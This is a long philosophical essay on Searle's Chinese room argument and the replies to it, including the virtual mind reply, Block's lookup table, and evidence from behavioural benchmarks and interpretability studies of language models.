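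In Copeland's account of how the gym could work, the men pass one another plastic tokens, green for excitation and red for inhibition, and each has a list of how many to give to whom. During training, they change their lists as a trainer shouts corrections. None of the men learns Chinese by handing out tokens, but it doesn't follow that the gym can't learn it. Copeland considers the inference from part to whole even more obviously mistaken here than in the original room.

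Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, likewise find it irrelevant that no one in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron understands English. They also object that the gym is far too small. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with over 10<sup>3</sup> connections on average. With one person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, the gym would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 earths. If someone assembled them all in the pattern of a human brain, the Churchlands would expect the system to think, slowly, though they don't claim to know that it would.

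Searle accepted that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation. One man working step by step can carry out any computation that a crowd can carry out in parallel. If he doesn't understand Chinese by doing so, Searle argued, neither does the crowd. The gym argument then depends on the single operator again, and on the disputed inference from him to the system.

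Copeland also uses Searle's point about simulated digestion against him. If a simulation can lack what the real thing has, then even if the gym understood nothing, that would not show that the network it simulates understands nothing. The inference would be sound if the simulation were perfect, because a perfect simulation of a computation would be that same computation. But Copeland doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about a gym that could perfectly simulate a network with perhaps a million billion connections, because such a gym is so far from anything real.

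Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the original room does not understand Chinese, but they doubted that he had proved it. They imagined a similar argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this creates electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light. The magnet produces waves of the same kind as light, but they oscillate about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly for anyone to see. The Churchlands conclude that a room can seem to contain no understanding simply because people don't yet know what understanding consists of.

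Searle rejected the comparison, arguing that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers except to bring about the program's next step. This is a good answer to someone who thinks an abstract program could have a mind, but functionalists make their claim about running programs, which also have physical effects.

The luminous room is also a weaker comparison because physicists could measure light and electromagnetic waves and find that they behave alike, while nobody has an equally clear list of measurements for understanding. The comparison shows that the critic in the dark room was too quick to deny that electromagnetic waves could be light, and that Searle was too quick to deny that manipulating symbols could produce understanding. It gives no reason to expect that manipulating symbols does produce understanding, and the Churchlands themselves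 thought rule-based programs had poor prospects.

### Finding a ship's position

For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship divided the work of navigation. Near land, the crew finds the ship's position by taking a fix. Sailors on either side of the ship aim a sighting instrument at landmarks such as towers or piers and read the compass direction of each. They report the directions by telephone to a recorder, who logs them. A plotter then draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction, and the ship is where the lines cross. Three lines usually form a small triangle, and the plotter takes a large one as a sign of error. The plotter also estimates where the ship will be next and picks landmarks for the following fix. The team repeats the cycle every few minutes.

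A sailor at the sighting instrument has to recognize a tower and read a number, and he can do both without knowing where the ship is. Hutchins treats the whole process of finding the ship's position as a computation spread over the crew, their instruments and the chart. He reads the Chinese room the same way. The man, the symbols and the rule book together seem to speak Chinese, which Hutchins takes to illustrate that a person inside a system can have different cognitive abilities from the system as a whole.

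The navigation team differs from Searle's room because its members know that they are navigating and the plotter can read the ship's position off the chart, so the position is not known only to the crew as a whole. Hutchins gives a stronger example. When the ship's main compass failed, the plotter and the recorder had to correct every bearing by adding several numbers. After many attempts they settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic, which neither had planned and which the team was using before either man recognized it. The group had a method that no member had worked out, although having a method is much less than understanding Chinese.

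If the operator knew Chinese, that would be the obvious explanation for the room's good answers, and nobody would need to credit the room with understanding. His ignorance rules him out as the one who understands, but a part's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole understands, and neither do the whole's good answers.

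## Which entity would be the one that understands

Anyone who says that the room understands Chinese although the man inside doesn't should be able to say what in the room does the understanding. "The system" is too vague an answer, because it could mean the man together with his papers, the program he follows, or something that exists only while he follows it. These have different properties. A program can exist in a thousand copies while only one man is running it, and the man still exists after he throws the papers away.

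### The candidates in the room

The operator is the obvious candidate, since he does all the active work and is the only thing in the room that certainly has a mind. But he cannot translate a single answer, and the philosopher David Cole adds another objection. Unlike Schank's story programs, a program capable of open conversation would need answers to questions such as "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Cole's argument, those answers would not be the operator's own. He may have had toast while the Chinese answer mentions rice porridge. His memories, beliefs and desires have no effect on the answers, and his only relevant trait is his industriousness.

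The rule book is a better candidate than the operator, because its rules determine the content of the answers. But it is only a text, and it stays the same whether or not anyone is asking questions. If the person outside mentioned a sick mother ten minutes ago, that information is on the operator's scratch paper, not in the book.

The program is what the rule book shares with all its copies and translations. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, frames the whole question as whether the program itself can be said to understand. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, a comment on Cole's argument, Rapaport (1990) rejects the program because it is passive. He prefers what computer scientists call a process, a program in execution. A process includes the program's text and a changing record of which instruction comes next and what values the variables have. The textbook from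 which Rapaport takes the distinction compares a process to a live animal and a program to a dead one.

The systems reply attributes understanding to the operator together with his equipment, since together they have everything needed to produce the answers. An argument that the philosopher Margaret Boden made against Searle in 1988 also causes trouble for this reply. She said that psychologists do not credit a brain with seeing bean sprouts or understanding English, because it is a person who sees and understands. The brain is the causal basis of intelligence but does not itself have it. She therefore accused Searle of a category mistake, or assigning a property to the wrong kind of thing, when he imagined himself inside a robot as its "brain" and looked for the understanding there. By the same reasoning, a man with a pile of paper might produce something that understands Chinese without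 being that something. Boden's remark about usage can't settle the matter alone, since many people are happy to say that a brain understands English, but it does distinguish what produces understanding from what has it.

### The virtual mind reply

The remaining candidate is a mind that the running process produces. Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested this reply when Searle's argument first appeared in 1980, and Cole later developed it. Its defenders agree with Searle that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, and they don't claim that the whole system does. They claim that a running system can create a virtual mind, a new agent distinct from both the system and its components, and that this agent could understand Chinese. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question for AI is whether the running computer creates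 understanding, not whether the computer itself understands.

The word "virtual" comes from computing, where one machine can be implemented on another. Rapaport's research group in Buffalo had a program called CASSIE, meant to model a person who uses language. Rapaport describes it as sitting on top of several layers. CASSIE was written in SNePS, a system for storing knowledge and reasoning with it, and SNePS was written in the programming language Lisp. One computer could run the Lisp directly, while another needed it translated into C and then into machine code. A programmer who wants to know why CASSIE gave a certain reply will look at CASSIE's own level, because the reasons are hard to find in the machine code, even though it carries out every step.

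In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, John McCarthy (1980) applies this idea to Searle's memorized rule book. He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not know Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that Jekyll meets "certain other conditions for understanding", which McCarthy doesn't list. The comparison with Stevenson's novel is only partial. The novel's two characters seem to take turns with one body, while in Searle's case both are present at once, because Hyde is working through the program that specifies Jekyll.

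McCarthy later called the two Man1 and Man2 in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), a draft reply to Searle's article of that year. He pointed out that computers constantly use one program to carry out another. He thought people find the idea strange because a human being does not ordinarily carry out several independent mental processes. If that were normal, one might have to say that Searle3 wrote the paper, and that Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it and nearly stopped him from mailing it.

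On this view, it is a mistake to ask the operator whether anyone understands. According to the philosopher John Haugeland, Searle's memorizing case has us imagine what it would be like to consciously carry out, in our own minds, the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. The operator only carries out the program's steps, so his failure to understand is irrelevant to whether the implemented mind understands. David Chalmers likewise calls the operator a "demon" who only keeps the causal process going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the room may contain "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", each arising from its own organization.

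Haugeland and Chalmers explain why the operator would know nothing of a second mind if there were one, but this gives no reason to believe there is one. Chalmers also refers to the organization that gives rise to "the Chinese experiences". This is a claim about conscious understanding, which needs more support than a claim about functional understanding.

### One program, two languages

In Cole's best argument for separating the mind from the system, the operator runs a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers come from someone who remembers a childhood in Chengdu, dislikes cities and says she knows no Korean. The Korean answers come from someone who grew up in Busan, would never live anywhere else and says he knows no Chinese. These biographies are only illustrations, since all that matters is that the two sets of memories and beliefs don't fit together. Rapaport,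 who calls this the "Kornese" room, adds that no information passes between the two halves of the program and that each keeps its own store of knowledge.

The argument that neither answerer is the operator has four steps, which Rapaport sets out in logical notation:

1. The Chinese answerer and the Korean answerer are different individuals.
2. The operator is related to both in the same way, so he is identical with both of them or with neither.
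3. If he were identical with both, they would be identical with each other, which contradicts step 1.
4. He is therefore identical with neither.

The same argument applies to the whole system. It produces both sets of answers in the same way, so there is no reason to identify it with the woman from Chengdu rather than the man from Busan, and it can't be both. Cole compares the case to a video game in which one character is clever and speaks Chinese and another is stupid and speaks only English. The console runs both characters, but it can't itself be both clever and stupid.

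The case for counting two minds is stronger because no information passes between the halves. A novelist can write letters in two voices, with incompatible memories, and still be one person, but the novelist knows both biographies and can compare them. Nothing in the room does this. The operator handles both sets of symbols but can read neither. Rapaport thinks that if the halves did share information, such as what each could see, the system would eventually realize that it understood both languages. There would then be much less reason to count two minds.

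Cole's first step also assumes that there are answerers to count. The argument shows that if running the program produces a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is neither the operator nor the system as a whole. It doesn't prove that the program produces such a mind.

Rapaport accepts the logic but says that identity is the wrong relation to discuss, because the operator implements the two answerers. But if the operator implements the Chinese answerer, he is presumably not identical with her, which is what Cole wanted to prove. Rapaport's real disagreement is with the further conclusion that the operator doesn't understand. In his view, every level that carries out the process, down to the physical machine, also understands, though it may not know that it does. He compares the operator to a student who computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by following instructions, without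 knowing that this is what she is computing.

The student is a good example of doing something without knowing it, but not of understanding something without knowing it, because she doesn't understand what a greatest common divisor is. Rapaport also describes a Korean scholar who understands Shakespeare's plays without knowing that the Korean texts he reads are translations. Unlike Searle's operator, though, the scholar can read his texts.

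Another weakness in Cole's argument is that it excludes only the system as a whole. Rapaport notes that the shared program could be split into two, each with its own record of variables and next steps. A defender of the systems reply could then say that there were always two systems sharing an operator, and that each answerer is one of them. Cole also argues that Searle could lose his job in the room and a successor could carry on the same conversation with the same Chinese-speaking mind. This is decisive against the operator but less so against a system, which could remain the same when its operator changes, as a ship does when its crew changes. Once the defender has narrowed the system to the process that produces one consistent set of answers, the systems reply seems to differ little from the virtual mind reply.

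### Harnad's objection

Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated this question by email in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. Harnad held that a virtual mind is only a set of symbols that people can consistently interpret as if it had a mind. If there is no difference between really having a property and being interpretable as having it, he said, then there is no difference between a real fire and a simulated one. Nobody could contradict the claim that a computer understood Chinese until Searle imagined a person inside the machine who reports that he understands nothing.

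The computer scientist Donald Perlis answered that Searle was in no position to tell whether the system understood Chinese. On the view Searle attacks, a mind arises at a higher level from steps that are not themselves mental, and Perlis argued that higher levels are by definition invisible from below. Searle asks whether anything else in him understands Chinese and answers no, but according to Perlis he gives no argument for that answer and so begs the question. Harnad replied that Searle never offered a proof. No one can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese, yet it is reasonable to believe that it doesn't. Harnad thought it equally reasonable to reject a theory that puts a hidden second mind in a man who has memorized some rules, and added that multiple personality usually has causes such as early abuse.

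Perlis is right that the person who memorizes the program would give the same report whether or not a second mind existed. Harnad's appeal to what normally splits a personality is also weak, because nobody has ever memorized a program of the required size. But Harnad is right that the virtual mind reply supplies no positive evidence of its own. The main reason to believe in the second mind is still the conversation, and philosophers have disagreed from the start about whether good conversation is reason enough.

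In their exchange about chess, Perlis imagines something like Turing's chess-playing paper machine, but with rules about dots on a screen and commands to a motor. Perlis says that chess is being played, but not in any interesting sense by the person who follows the rules. Harnad denies that anyone is playing chess, because "there is nobody home". His denial is hard to accept if playing requires only legal and effective moves, but if it requires a conscious player, Perlis has not shown that there is one. Harnad also thinks that only something capable of conscious understanding can understand anything, even unconsciously. His objection is therefore much stronger against a conscious virtual mind than against a functional one.

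Hayes gave another reason to discount the operator's testimony. He argued that a man who consciously follows rules, and who could stop at any time and go for coffee, is only simulating a machine that runs the program, not running it himself. The philosopher Ned Block replied that deciding to obey the rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them, and Perlis pointed out that users can interrupt a computer too. Hayes conceded that on his view human clerks could never make up a computer. That is hard to accept, since the clerks would go through the same steps as a computer on the same inputs and reach the same results. The virtual mind reply doesn't depend on Hayes's claim, because it already explains why the operator notices nothing.

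### Penrose's objection

The physicist Roger Penrose, who does not believe that computation can account for consciousness, finds the idea of a virtual mind unbelievable. He imagines the Chinese gym enlarged to the size of India, with the population doing the processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as finding it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" should accompany a person's work on the program without affecting that person's own consciousness.

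Calling the virtual mind "disembodied" is unfair to the reply, since that mind would depend entirely on physical events and would stop if the people stopped. It is also unclear why the virtual mind should affect the people's own consciousness. Cole had already imagined the reverse case in 1984, in which each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbors. He argued that such neurons would find it just as implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. Since they would be wrong, the example is a good reason to distrust the intuitions of the parts, and of anyone who imagines being one, but it does not show that Penrose's India would have a mind.

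### An experiment with letters

In 2005 Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the matter by experiment. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, with letters in place of the numbers. In such a field, every sum or product is again one of the same few numbers, somewhat as adding hours on a clock always gives another hour. The participants first looked up the rules in a table and eventually memorized them, as Searle's operator does when he leaves the room. Those who did not know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning.

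That agrees with Searle, but a virtual mind might understand the letters without the participant knowing it. Kaernbach therefore also used reaction times. For example, someone who grasps that a certain letter means zero might immediately answer any sum containing it, and this pattern could reveal an understanding that the person can't report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test of the virtual mind theory had negative results.

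The experiment is evidence that people can memorize a small set of rules without any detectable understanding arising in them. It can't show much about a program that holds conversations. Defenders of the virtual mind reply don't have to claim that a short table of letters produces a mind, and McCarthy had explicitly required further conditions. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because the participants might have unconsciously worked out some of the arithmetic themselves.

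### How to identify the candidate

The arguments about the room suggest a procedure for other systems:

1. List the candidates, including each component, the program, the whole system and whatever the running process may produce.
2. Ask whose memories and aims the answers express.
3. Replace one component at a time and check whether those memories and aims change.

The second step can draw on more than conversation. In his draft letter, McCarthy imagines a scientist who can inspect a computer's memory and match parts of it to Chinese characters, to statements about the world and to goals in the conversation. The scientist then checks whether the system does what, on this reading, it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thought a very different reading was about as likely to fit as well as all the air in a room was to gather at one end. He considered it optional to add that the system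 "really has" these beliefs. Harnad would say that even a unique interpretation is still an interpretation. But a judge can at least use it to identify which beliefs are in question and to see that they aren't the operator's.

For a room that can hold an open conversation, the third step would probably go as follows:

| Change | Effect on the Chinese answers |
|---|---|
| A new operator takes over | Same memories and opinions, perhaps at a different speed |
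| A translator puts the rules into French for a French operator | None |
| Someone destroys the notes on the current conversation | The answerer forgets what the other person said |
| Someone exchanges the stored life history for another | Different memories, and arguably a different answerer |

Replacing a component can also change the answers without changing whose answers they are, because a faulty component can spoil an output that it didn't determine. When the student from Saratov left Dneprov's stadium, "effort" became "ekkedt", but nobody would conclude that the sentence had expressed her aims. The stadium's translation expressed no translator's memories or aims, so by this procedure there is a process that translates but no separate person who might be doing it. When an AI model runs in many copies at once, a judge also has to decide how many candidates there are.

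## Why correct answers are not enough, and what to look for inside

People usually decide whether someone understands Chinese by talking to them in Chinese, without examining their brain. Some of Searle's critics asked why a machine that converses equally well should have to pass a harder test. Their objection, known as the other minds reply, holds that behavior is the only evidence anyone has that other people understand anything, so whoever accepts that evidence from people must in principle accept it from computers.

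Searle answered that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that he can't be attributing just a computation and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that people would presumably credit a visiting alien with understanding based on its conversation, so they need a reason to treat a robot differently.

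Searle is right to distinguish understanding from the evidence for it, just as a doctor distinguishes an infection from the fever it causes. But his claim that correct answers can occur without understanding relies on the Chinese room, and his critics dispute what happens there. A better reason to be more careful with machines than with people is that a machine may produce a good answer in a way that no human could. We can assume that another person's sentences come about in roughly the way ours do, because that person also has a human brain and learned to talk as a child, but we can't assume this about a machine.

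### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an extreme case to argue against the idea that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block wanted an example that did not depend on gullible judges, so his machine gives sensible replies to everything. Joseph Weizenbaum had already written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," it picked one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but anyone who set out to test the program could soon expose it.

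To build Block's machine, a large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second speaker always makes sense. The team keeps the answers consistent by imagining how one particular person would reply, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

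Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he calls psychologism. He rules out only certain ways of producing answers, such as looking them up in a list, so a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. If humans had traded and swapped movies with Martians for years and then discovered that Martian minds work quite differently, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

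### The size of the table

Block also describes a machine that needs less storage because it keeps only one reply to each thing the questioner might say at each point. Suppose the questioner speaks ten times and can choose from a million sensible sentences each time. The first turn requires 10<sup>6</sup> stored replies. Each of those openings can continue in a million ways, so the second turn requires 10<sup>12</sup>, and the tenth requires 10<sup>60</sup>. The Earth has roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, so even at one atom per reply, this ten-turn conversation would require billions of Earths. For an hour-long conversation with the original machine, Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings.

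Block's machine would be too big to build, so any real system that holds long conversations on open topics must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This makes good conversation better evidence of intelligence than his example might suggest. But the example still counts against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Under that definition, a machine that replied sensibly without intelligence would be a contradiction, whereas the only obstacle to Block's machine is its size.

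As a repair, Daniel Dennett suggested calling a system intelligent if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Block is right about that, and the condition is reasonable.

The arithmetic does not rule out smaller tables. Block notes that people in a long test would get bored, misread sentences and lose track of the conversation. A machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest stock of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. Such a machine is a more realistic worry than the complete table, and we could not detect it by its size alone.

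### Lists and general rules

Block's machine is a problem for behaviorism, which explains mental states through behavior and dispositions to behave. Functionalism differs because it also concerns the states between input and output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey accused Searle of burdening functionalism with behaviorism's "blackbox" character. In Rey's version of functionalism, passing the Turing test is not enough for thought, and understanding a language is not a matter of following a conversation manual.

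Rey sketches what he calls "a modest mind", which perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world, and handles language by translating sentences into those representations and back. Block's table could in principle print the same sentences, but nothing in it would function as a belief or a goal. Defenders of the systems reply can use this difference to specify what kind of program they mean, which they needed to do to exclude Searle's stomach. Searle never says how his rule book works, and if it is Block's table, functionalists should agree with him that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

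Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rule book can't be a table. The argument uses arithmetic:

1. Someone outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two whole numbers, so there are infinitely many possible questions.
2. Every entry in a table takes up some space, so a table of all the answers would need infinite space.
3. The rule book is finite.
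4. Its section on arithmetic must therefore contain a general procedure.

Such a procedure can be very short. Choi describes a man with scratch paper who can only add single digits and carry. By adding repeatedly, he can multiply numbers of any length, and as the numbers grow he needs more paper but no more rules. Choi estimates that the ten-by-ten multiplication table and the rules for using it on longer numbers take about 800 bits. Choi concludes that a system knows a subject if it can give ever more independent correct answers while its description stays the same length. If the description has to grow with the number of answers, the system is only memorizing.

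The proof works only if there is no limit to the questions. In an hour, a questioner can type numbers only up to a certain length, and a finite table could cover all of those. Choi admits that Block's challenge "appears to survive" for limited conversations, but objects that the table would be too big. A table for 100-word conversations, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. Nobody could build such a table, but Block never claimed that anyone could.

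Choi's standard is also lenient, since an ordinary multiplication program meets it. Searle's operator could follow the whole procedure without realizing that the symbols were numbers, much as the adders in New York handled negative numbers they did not understand. So the argument supports the claim that a room with unlimited arithmetic contains general procedures, but it leaves open whether those procedures, or the room that runs them, understand anything.

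### Testing from outside

A judge who can't look inside can still ask questions that a stored list or a shortcut would probably get wrong. For a program like SAM, which answered questions about restaurant stories, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New case | The diners in the story pay at the door | The answers depend on one stored order of events |
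| Close variant | The characters have different names | The answers depend on the wording |
| Consistency | The judge asks the same question ten times | The system has the ability but doesn't always use it |
| Transfer | The system must write out the diners' bill | The information serves only one kind of question |
| Disabled component | The judge removes the restaurant script | The answers that fail depended on the script |

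*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied the tests for close variants and consistency to 18 language models. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions four times.

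The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers right, their average fell to 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that was right 97 percent of the time and erred at random would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, and random errors at that rate would leave only about 21 percent of such sets perfect. The researchers did not test people on repeats or variants, so the 86 percent does not show that the models understand less than people do. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, which makes errors more common than they would be in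 everyday use.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. A model that lacked an ability would tend to fail all four versions of a question. Among the 12 best models, most of the four-version groups with any error had errors on only one version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and very few failed any of the other three. The models seem to have the relevant abilities but lose them when certain details change. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which may be only weak evidence about understanding, since a person who knows how to count can still miscount the keys on a crowded ring.

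About 8 percent of the wrong answers are more troubling. In these, the model answered as if a false premise were true, or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. A student who has memorized last year's exam makes the same mistake. If the judge had used only the original riddle, the judge would have mistaken a stored answer for a general ability to reason about the problem.

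A wrong final answer can also hide correct work. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the response contained the correct result, derived step by step, but gave a different one at the end. A judge who saw only the last line could not tell these failures from guesses.

### Looking inside language models

Researchers can also examine and change the calculations inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review this work in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what the model connects.

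A model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model was given text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences the model's output.

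The next level concerns facts and how they change. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The training data left out every game that began with one opening, about a quarter of the possible games, but the model still produced legal moves in them. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

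A skeptic could reply that information may be recoverable from a system that doesn't use it. An expert could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but nobody would say the model understands them. To test whether their Othello model used its internal record of the board, Li and colleagues changed a disc in that record from black to white. The model began to choose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares the model to a crow that overhears two people calling out their moves and starts to call legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. When they move a few, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

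At the highest level, a model finds a principle that covers many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where the count returns to zero after 112, so 55 plus 71 makes 13. The model first memorized the sums it was trained on and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers found a general method inside the model that treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations.

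To see how the change had happened, they disabled the general method at different points in training, then disabled everything except that method. The method had developed gradually alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only after further training removed the memorized answers.

This is a small, real example of Block's argument. There are only 12,769 possible sums on a loop of 113, so a complete table would be easy to store. The model gave the same correct answers on its training sums before and after the change. An observer could tell that it was now producing them differently only by testing it on new sums or looking inside.

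Models that learn general methods sometimes still use shortcuts. Near the end of an Othello game, the model seemed to rely less on its internal record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough with few squares left. Language models also memorize passages verbatim and use statistics about short runs of words. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that it is more useful to ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task than whether language models in general understand. A mixture of general methods and shortcuts could explain why a model that can reason about a riddle sometimes gives the textbook answer anyway. But Kelly and colleagues did not look inside their models, so this is only a plausible guess.

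Much of the clearest evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use now, and Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model. The review reports, though, that larger language models also seem to add numbers by combining several cycles. Playing legal Othello is still much simpler than keeping track of the outside world, which has no fixed set of squares.

### Whose work an answer is

Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and so on. Anyone who watched only one board would think Jones was a genius. Block got the example from colleagues, and Georges Rey told him it had really happened.

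A two-way radio gives sensible replies as long as there is a sensible person at the other end, and nobody credits the radio with them. Crediting the wrong component is easier with a compound AI system, because its components can all look clever. A judge who saw only a correct proof from AlphaGeometry might credit the language model, which suggests constructions, with logical steps that the logic program took.

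Disabling components can help correct such errors, especially if the judge disables one part and then, in a separate test, everything except that part, as Nanda and colleagues did. For AlphaGeometry, the judge would run the logic program without the language model's suggestions, and then the language model without the logic program. If neither can prove alone a theorem that they prove together, the credit belongs to the combination.

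Removing a single component can mislead the judge about what it does. Cutting the power stops the system from producing any proofs, even though the power supply doesn't find them. Removing a component may also change nothing because another takes over its job. The judge usually learns more by replacing a component with a weaker one and looking at which answers change, and how.

However, crediting the right component does not explain what is wrong with Block's table. If the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, there would be no programmers to credit, but Block says it would be just as unintelligent because it would still only look things up.

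### What looking inside can settle

Researchers can look inside a system to find out whether an answer came from a stored case or a general method, and which internal records affected it. This can confirm or refute a claim of functional understanding, provided that someone has first said what such understanding requires. Block admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, and could only give a clear example of something that lacks it. Searle could accept every finding about the model that adds by rotating around a circle and still deny that it understands numbers. He also denied that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, cell by cell.

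Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. Li and colleagues first looked for Othello-GPT's board with simple probes for black and white discs, which did badly. Nanda and colleagues later recovered the board almost perfectly with equally simple probes for "mine" and "yours", because the model recorded each disc relative to the player whose turn it was.

Even a complete account of a model's mechanism can leave open what its records are about. Othello-GPT keeps a record of 64 squares and uses it to choose moves. But it has only received lists of moves, and nothing in its calculations connects the record to a wooden board with discs on it.

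## How symbols inside the system come to be about the world

Searle's operator could handle the Chinese word for "hamburger" for years without learning what it means. Most English speakers learned the English word by seeing, making or eating hamburgers, or by hearing other people talk about them. Some of Searle's critics therefore agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but attributed this to its isolation and thought that a computer in contact with the world could learn what its symbols mean.

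### The robot reply

Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see through a television camera and act with arms and legs. According to this robot reply, symbols get their meaning from their causes and effects. If the sight of a hamburger produces a certain symbol, and that symbol makes the robot's arm reach for a bun, the symbol is about hamburgers.

Searle points out that the robot reply is inconsistent with the claim that thinking is only a matter of handling symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right, so anyone who relies on the reply has abandoned strong AI as he defined it. But a robot might still understand Chinese even if its program alone doesn't make it understand.

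Searle also denies that a computer would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a camera and motors. He imagines himself inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the camera's output arrives as binary digits on a ticker tape in a corner of the room. The tape gives him more work but doesn't help him learn what any Chinese character means.

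Searle describes a component that does not know its role in the whole, and a part's ignorance doesn't settle what is true of the whole. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats his argument as setting the task of explaining how a system's symbols can acquire meaning when the part that handles them deals only in syntax. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) adds that the operator is an odd stand-in for that part. He understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. A computer's processor does none of this, so it cannot try and fail to find meaning in the symbols as he does.

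Searle admits that people would find it "irresistible" to credit a robot with intentionality if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing else about it. He says that once they learned a man inside was matching shapes by rule, they would see only "an ingenious mechanical dummy". But explaining the robot's behavior by those rules doesn't obviously rule out explaining it by intentionality too. A complete account of someone's nerve cells would explain every movement of her arm, and it would still be true that she reached out because she saw a hamburger.

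### Fodor's two positions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had considered only one kind of causal link. Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He thought connections running through a man in the robot's head were the wrong kind. He admitted that nobody knew which kind was right, but the failure of one kind does not show that every kind would fail.

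Fodor's logic is sound, but he still had to explain why having the man in the system is a problem, because as long as the man follows the rules, the same sights lead to the same movements as they would with a chip in his place.

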